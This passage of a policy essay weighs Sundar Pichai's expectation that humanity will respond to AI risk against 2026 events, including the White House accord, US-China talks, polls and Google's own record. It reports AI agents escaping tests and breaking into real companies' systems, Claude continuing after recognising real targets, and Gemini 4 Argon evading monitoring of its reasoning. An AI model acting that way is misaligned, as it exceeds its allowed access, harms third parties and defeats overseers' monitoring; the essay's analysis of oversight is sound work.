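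In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Yet in August, Anthropic said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Shah put little faith in company promises, and Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the absence of a promise may not be a good guide to what a company will do either. A company that has just discovered that its models have accessed other people's computers has reasons to stop whatever its policy says, including the lawsuits it might face if it happened again.

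### The White House accord

On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Donald Trump. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the work. The companies had been facing demands for these measures. A shared standard makes it easier for each company to spend money on safety without worrying that its rivals are spending nothing.

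But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It also lets each company decide how fast to develop AI. An auditor can report that a developer has skipped a test, but can't stop the next training run. A signatory that believed a rival was about to overtake it would therefore have almost as much reason to hurry as it had before the accord.

Trump did not intend the accord to slow anyone down. A few days earlier, he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. He gave the same reason Vance had, that China might not stop.

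### Talks between the United States and China

If China is the reason for not slowing down, an agreement with China should remove that reason. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

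The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation.

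Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is less clear whether officials have held the separate session that the White House promised to hold by November. Coverage of the summit is mostly about what the two leaders told each other.

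The military agreement has serious limits. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, so neither can hold the other to a published text. It also would not have covered the incidents that alarmed people in 2026, which all involved commercial models in tests run by private companies. Its central idea, human control, also needs a definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make. Without such limits, he expected fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

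The US and China kept competing while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies could rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the restrictions would test a fragile improvement in relations. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the contest for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US military was also expanding its use of AI, and on 30 September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. Rivals can talk while they compete because an incident channel, like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, doesn't require either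 side to give up anything it hopes to win.

Trump's position shifted somewhat during the autumn. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails, but in November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Two remarks reported in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*, suggest the shift was limited. Trump would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, he also said at the summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" but that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

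Tan's model predicts that fear of catastrophe will not stop a race when a leader believes that the winner takes everything. Trump's willingness to discuss regulation with Xi suggests that he thinks the race can be controlled at least partly. But he has so far supported only measures that would leave the American lead intact.

### Laws that were already on the way

Most of the binding rules on frontier AI in force or about to take effect in late 2026 predate the incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January. New York had settled the final text of its RAISE Act by April, and the law applies from January 2027. Anthropic had supported both laws and a similar bill in Illinois before Amodei wrote in June that such laws were no longer enough.

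On 2 August, three weeks after the attack, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, but legislators had set that date when they passed the AI Act in 2024. Meanwhile, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until December 2027 and the rest until August 2028. These duties concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay has little to do with runaway agents, but it does show that legislation can proceed as planned even when current events seem to favour a different course.

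The US government had also used binding powers before the letter appeared. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

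These restrictions may be the best evidence for Pichai's argument in this episode. Officials acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for one to hurt somebody, and the companies had to comply. But export controls are meant to keep dangerous technology away from other countries. They give officials a reason to delay a release, but much less reason to object when a company trains a risky model and keeps it at home. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release that export controls might have delayed.

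Members of Congress proposed several new laws. One was called the AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article published by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement in the military's use of AI. In October Pointer reported that none of the proposals was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterm elections. Kelly's bills had still not passed by late November, when another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed from leading scientists and engineers. She wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it "can't wait until 2027".

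The lack of a federal law by November is weak evidence that none will come, because four months is a short time to pass one. Congress took far longer after the Exxon Valdez spill. But the elections took up much of the period when people were most alarmed, and Downs's theory of public attention implies that the same bill will be harder to pass once the alarm has faded.

### What the public thought

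Polls taken in September found that Americans were worried about AI and wanted it to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. A week earlier, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov had surveyed Americans for *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The table compares both polls with the AI Policy Institute's June poll.

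| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June, before the attack | 1,007 likely voters | 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few to stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | US adults | 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" |

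These polls can't show whether the incidents caused this concern. The June poll used a different question and a different group from AP-NORC's, so its higher figure (86% against 64%) doesn't mean that people became less worried after agents broke into Hugging Face. Concern was also widespread in surveys from 2021 and 2023. To measure the effect of the incidents, a pollster would have to put the same question to similar samples before and after July.

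The September polls better show what people would trade for safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans polled by AP-NORC said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, the president's main argument against slowing down.

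The public's views look closer to the president's in the CBS poll. Most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They also wanted development to slow down, and both can happen only if China slows down too. Many voters may therefore support an agreement with China but turn against a pause that only American companies observed.

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 67% of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling it. Yet he faced little pressure from the opposition. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Voters who want slower development can't easily vote for it if neither party is clearly known for delivering it.

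Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His answer fits the research on messages about AI, which found that messages about jobs move people more than messages about extinction.

### How each of the four premises held up

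People could see the danger in 2026 before it became irreversible. The models' attacks caused limited damage, and investigators reconstructed much of what had happened. But the record contains only incidents that somebody detected, and some took a long time to become public. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and it disclosed them at the end of July. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, which suggests that many of them had not noticed it. The incidents are good evidence that clumsy misbehaviour will be discovered. A more capable system that hid its activity would not appear in this record, so nobody can infer from it how many such systems there are.

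Most AI company leaders believed the danger was serious, and several had believed it before July. In November Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. The views of heads of government were less clear. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, and Trump called the technology "almost completely good".

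Bessent treated the incidents of 2026 as a reason to speed up. In the interview about the Shenzhen agreement, he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American developers to stay ahead. The best-known attack of the year came from an American developer's models, though Chinese models may well have been involved in others. His response suggests that an accident alone is not enough to make officials worry about their own country's technology when they already have a rival to blame.

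Joint action was the weakest part of the response. The steps that required the most sacrifice, such as halting training and cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, were decisions that single companies made about their own models. The steps that companies or countries took together were voluntary and required little of them. This is the reverse of what Pichai's argument requires, since he relies on a shared danger to produce an effort that nobody would make alone. However, the pauses contradict the strongest form of the claim that no company can slow down by itself. OpenAI paused twice in one summer and remained among the leaders, so a company can evidently stop for two weeks without falling far behind. We don't know whether one could stop for six months while its rivals continued, because none of them tried.

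We don't yet know whether the response will work in time, and a few more months without a catastrophe would not settle the question. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% or that new safeguards have cut it to 1%. The chance of getting through four months without a catastrophe is 98.3% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so four such months should raise this person's probability that the safeguards worked from 50% to only 50.3%. Reaching 90% would take more than 50 years without a catastrophe. AI systems will also keep changing, so safeguards that contain today's models may fail to contain those of 2028.

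Smaller failures can provide evidence sooner because there are more of them. If each new generation of models escapes from its tests less often than the last, and outside reviewers confirm the count, developers are probably making progress. The September escape at OpenAI is discouraging by this measure. But the company was also looking much harder by then, and a developer that improves its monitoring will find more escapes for a while even if fewer are happening.

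## What the argument asks of Google

Pichai predicted that humanity would respond if the risk from AI was high. That prediction is partly about his own company, because Google helps to create the risk and is part of the humanity that has to respond. Since he is relying on that response, Google ought to contribute to it.

Pichai thinks the underlying risk is high, so he has less excuse for leaving the response to others than an executive who thought the risk was tiny.

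Each of the four premises of his argument gives Google something to do:

| What the argument assumes | What Google would have to do |
|---|---|
| People see the danger before it is irreversible | Disclose danger signs early |
| Enough people with power believe it | Let outsiders test its models and check its claims |
| Alarm turns into joint action | Accept rules that bind it and its rivals |
| The action works in time | Say in advance what would make it stop |

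Pichai hasn't endorsed this list. It is less demanding than what Yudkowsky and Soares call for, since a company could do all four things and keep building AI until it met its own conditions for stopping.

### The Gemini break-ins

In May 2026 Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave Google's Gemini a hacking exercise against a fictional company. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes two mistakes in the set-up. The fictional company's name overlapped with a real internet domain, and some test environments had unintended internet access. In one run, Gemini tried passwords until it got into a real company's system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems.

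Google gave a fairly reassuring account. It said that Gemini stopped after working out that the systems belonged to real companies, that the break-ins caused no damage, and that the three companies had been told. In similar tests, Anthropic's Claude carried on after recognising that its targets were real, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

The timing is harder to defend. Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July, around the time Anthropic disclosed its own. Google confirmed Gemini's about seven weeks later, on 18 September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. When Amodei called for a slowdown six days before Google's confirmation, voters and lawmakers following the debate did not yet know that a Google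 model had also broken into other companies.

Google said it had no need to announce the incident because its safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Under that standard, the public would hear about accidents but almost no near misses. One safeguard did fail, since the test was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Gemini limited the harm by stopping on its own, but only after it had got in.

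Disclosure would have done Google little harm, because the set-up was Irregular's mistake and the model stopped after identifying its targets as real, which is encouraging for people who hope developers can control AI. Google's silence matters mainly as a precedent. If a company won't voluntarily disclose an incident that makes its model look fairly good, outsiders have little reason to expect it to disclose a worse one.

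### Who gets to check

Irregular is an outside evaluator, and its mistake shows that outside testing can create risks. But Irregular also told the developers what had happened. Google has a financial interest in its models appearing safe, so ministers and rival companies are more likely to believe its warnings and reassurances if someone else has checked them.

Google has accepted a fair amount of checking. In May, it agreed, along with Microsoft and xAI, to let a Commerce Department centre assess early versions of its models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. When Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, it said it was taking part in the Trump administration's voluntary early-access process. The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026)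 reported that Google gave the model to selected cybersecurity partners first and set no date for public release.

However, checks before release do not cover what happens inside the company. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon for programming and research when Google announced it, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Such checks would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

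The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit in September could cover this period, because they would have permanent, employee-like access and could study models during training. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and ran it until the summer, was its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist when he backed Amodei's essay. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* quotes him as saying that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that its details needed work. In that statement, he did not promise evaluators the same access to Google.

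Pichai went somewhat further when he signed the White House accord. Its auditors are expected to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence*. The company designs those controls, so the auditors could do this without judging whether the controls are strict enough.

Google also published a 217-page safety report on Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the report in detail in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes its length but says he often could not tell what the results meant. He also accuses Google of changing which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead. Two of the findings he describes make outside access during training more valuable. Argon shows much more awareness of being tested than earlier models did, and it can often evade monitoring of its written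 reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

### Rules Google opposed and rules it proposed

If Pichai expects humanity to act together, he should want laws that bind Google and its rivals alike.

Google's record on AI bills is mixed at best. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 Google took the position "Oppose Unless Amended" on California's SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest models. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about the bill. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that opponents said compliance costs could cripple startups.

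Since then, the opposition has often come from trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, opposed New York's RAISE Act. A California State Assembly analysis lists the same association as opposing SB 53 unless it was amended. A trade group doesn't speak for each member on every point, but Google could have publicly supported SB 53, as Anthropic did.

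In 2026 Google began to propose rules of its own. In a June policy paper, it called for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The organization would set safety standards and oversee audits before companies released their most advanced models. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that the regulated companies would pay for the regulator and help govern it. He also worries that Google wants the regulator to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", because that duty may make it hard for the regulator to delay anything.

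The following month Hassabis published a similar plan under his own name. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would at first share their models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would bind Google in a way that the White House accord does not.

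The power to keep a model off the market also matters more than fines. A draft federal bill from June would require audits every six months and fine developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Alphabet takes in $1 million in a little over a minute, based on its second-quarter revenue of $119.8 billion.

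Google can fairly say that one national law would be better than fifty state laws, and that opposing a badly drafted bill is not the same as opposing regulation. But a company can also favour regulation in general while weakening it in the details. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was pushing for loopholes in the state laws it was helping to write. Those laws cover chatbots, not catastrophic risks, so this lobbying is only indirect evidence of how Google would treat a law on frontier models.

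Google may soon have to choose whether to support a bill that could block a model's release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If the new Congress takes up such a bill, Google's lobbying on it will be better evidence of the company's position than its policy papers.

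Internal promises are a poor substitute for such a law. Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, who said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US military use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen.

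### What would make Google stop

In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A podcast host asked Pichai why he couldn't just email his engineers to tell them to pause. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him as saying there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He approved of the letter's spirit and said AI was too important not to regulate well.

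His answer was reasonable at the time. GPT-4 was two weeks old, nobody had agreed how to verify a pause, and the six-month pause the letter called for would have been hard to enforce. But he didn't say what would change his mind, such as a particular danger or an agreement among particular companies.

Google has since published thresholds for dangerous abilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. The third version added harmful manipulation and paid more attention to systems that might resist being shut down, according to *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. Mowshowitz reports that Google could not rule out that its Argon model had reached various thresholds. Google released Argon in stages, so the thresholds apparently require more care but don't require the company to stop. Releasing Argon may have been the right decision, since even Mowshowitz doesn't consider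 the model alarming, but it is still unclear what Google would have to find before it abandoned a model.

Hassabis comes closer to an answer. He writes that people can solve the technical problems only if they give themselves enough time, and that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". The standards body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

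Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once tests showed that models were dangerous. That is slightly unfair, because Hassabis does discuss a slowdown, but he doesn't say what would make one necessary or who would decide. If nobody settled these questions in advance, the people responsible would have to do so during an emergency, while each company argued that its own model was safe enough.

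A useful condition would be specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, Google could promise to stop training larger models if evaluators found that its current one could hide its actions from monitors, and to resume only after they confirmed a fix. Google might choose the wrong test, but it could revise the test in public, and competitors would know what to expect.

### Pichai's answer in October 2026

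By October Pichai was more specific about what should happen than he had been on Fridman's podcast. Kantrowitz pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped and that Google's had entered a site they shouldn't have. He asked whether these incidents were cause for concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that such self-improvement contributed to Argon.

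Pichai said Google was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement because AI agents were helping human researchers rather than replacing them. He expected more progress in the coming year.

Pichai said that researchers were working hard on alignment, or making models do what people intend, but that "there are clear gaps". He said Google therefore also isolated its models and monitored them as they worked, so that staff could intervene if a model did something unexpected. He also said the industry had to improve constantly and set aside enough computing power to deploy models safely. The Gemini break-ins exposed a limit to this approach, because they happened in tests that another company ran and Google heard about them more than two months later.

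Pichai then asked himself whether all this was enough, and said it was "reasonable to be worried". He wanted companies to adopt common standards and let independent evaluators check their work, just as businesses follow accounting standards and have independent auditors. He said regulation would "end up playing a role".

These are roughly the second and third duties on the list, and they are a better guide to action than faith in humanity. But Pichai spoke mostly about what "we as an industry" should do. He did not say by what date Google would admit evaluators on Anthropic's terms, which laws it would support or what findings would make it stop.

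His comparison with accounting also implies more regulation than he asked for. The law requires American companies that sell shares to the public to hire auditors. That requirement didn't prevent the collapse in 2001 of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. If AI follows the same path, independent evaluation will become reliable only after a scandal, unless companies and governments learn from Enron.

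### The case for staying at the frontier

Pichai also told Kantrowitz that Google was committed to the frontier and wouldn't "do it any other way". One reason he gave was that developers of the most advanced models see new capabilities earlier than others, which helps them prepare. He was talking mainly about research and products, but the point applies to safety too, because researchers can't study how an advanced model behaves until someone has built it.

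This and his question from 2023 form Google's best defence. If Google stopped alone, its competitors would continue. The most capable models would then come from companies that may be less careful, and Google's safety researchers would no longer see the dangers first.

The summer of 2026 offers some evidence, because Google fell behind without meaning to. Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June, but Google repeatedly delayed the model and then dropped it. Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models, and the pauses they took that summer had other causes. So Google's absence from the lead did not slow the race, which is what its defence would predict. However, its rivals knew it was trying to catch up, and they might react differently to a company that had chosen to hold back and let inspectors confirm it.

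The delay also did Google less harm than the defence implies. By the end of September, Google had a model it considered comparable to its rivals' best. Since it recovered from an accidental delay of several months, it could probably recover from a deliberate delay of a few months.

Google might lose less from a pause than its competitors would. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic came first. Pichai said that Google's cloud business was giving up revenue because frontier research needed the computing power. During a pause, Google could rent some of that capacity to customers, although renting it to another frontier developer would undermine the pause.

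Google's spending doesn't suggest that it expects a pause. In February, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pichai had rejected fears of a bubble. In May he said Google had built as much computing capacity in two years as in the previous twenty (*Sundar Pichai, CEO de Google, habló de cómputo al límite, modelos chinos*, Infobae, 2026). Alphabet raised its investment plans for 2026 again in July (*Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, Stanciuc, 2026). *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) put the new total at $195 billion to $205 billion. That is about two-fifths of Alphabet's yearly revenue at the second-quarter rate.

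Much of this capacity serves cloud customers, so the total doesn't measure how hard Google is racing. But the company also has to decide on capacity years ahead. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reported Pichai saying in October that Google's computing power at the time resulted from decisions he made in 2024. The capacity he orders in 2026 may therefore determine how fast Google can go in 2028, and its rivals will plan accordingly.

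Seeing dangers early helps society only if Google shares what it sees. The long report on Argon counts in Google's favour, but the company also stayed silent about Gemini for seven weeks, during which its early knowledge did nothing to help the public respond.

The fear of handing the lead to others creates the same collective action problem that Pichai expects people to solve. OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers can all say what he said in 2023. If they are all correct that nobody else would hold back, he has no grounds for expecting humanity to unite. But if his expectation is sound, other developers would hold back under some conditions, and Google could help create those conditions by showing restraint.

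Pichai can resolve this contradiction by arguing that companies would stop together if governments arranged it, even though none will stop alone. This fits what he said in 2023 and is probably the fairest reading of his position. On this reading, Google doesn't have to pause alone, but it should still help governments arrange a joint pause.

Google could start by promising to pause training above a certain scale if the other frontier developers did the same and inspectors could confirm it. Google would lose nothing if the other developers refused, and the offer would make undecided developers more confident that Google would hold back. In the race models, that confidence can determine whether restraint is worthwhile.

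American competition law may be an obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* says it isn't clear whether the authorities would let companies coordinate their pace. Google could publicly ask the authorities for permission. Pichai could have raised this when he, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI met Trump to sign the one-page accord, which doesn't specify when any of the companies would slow down.
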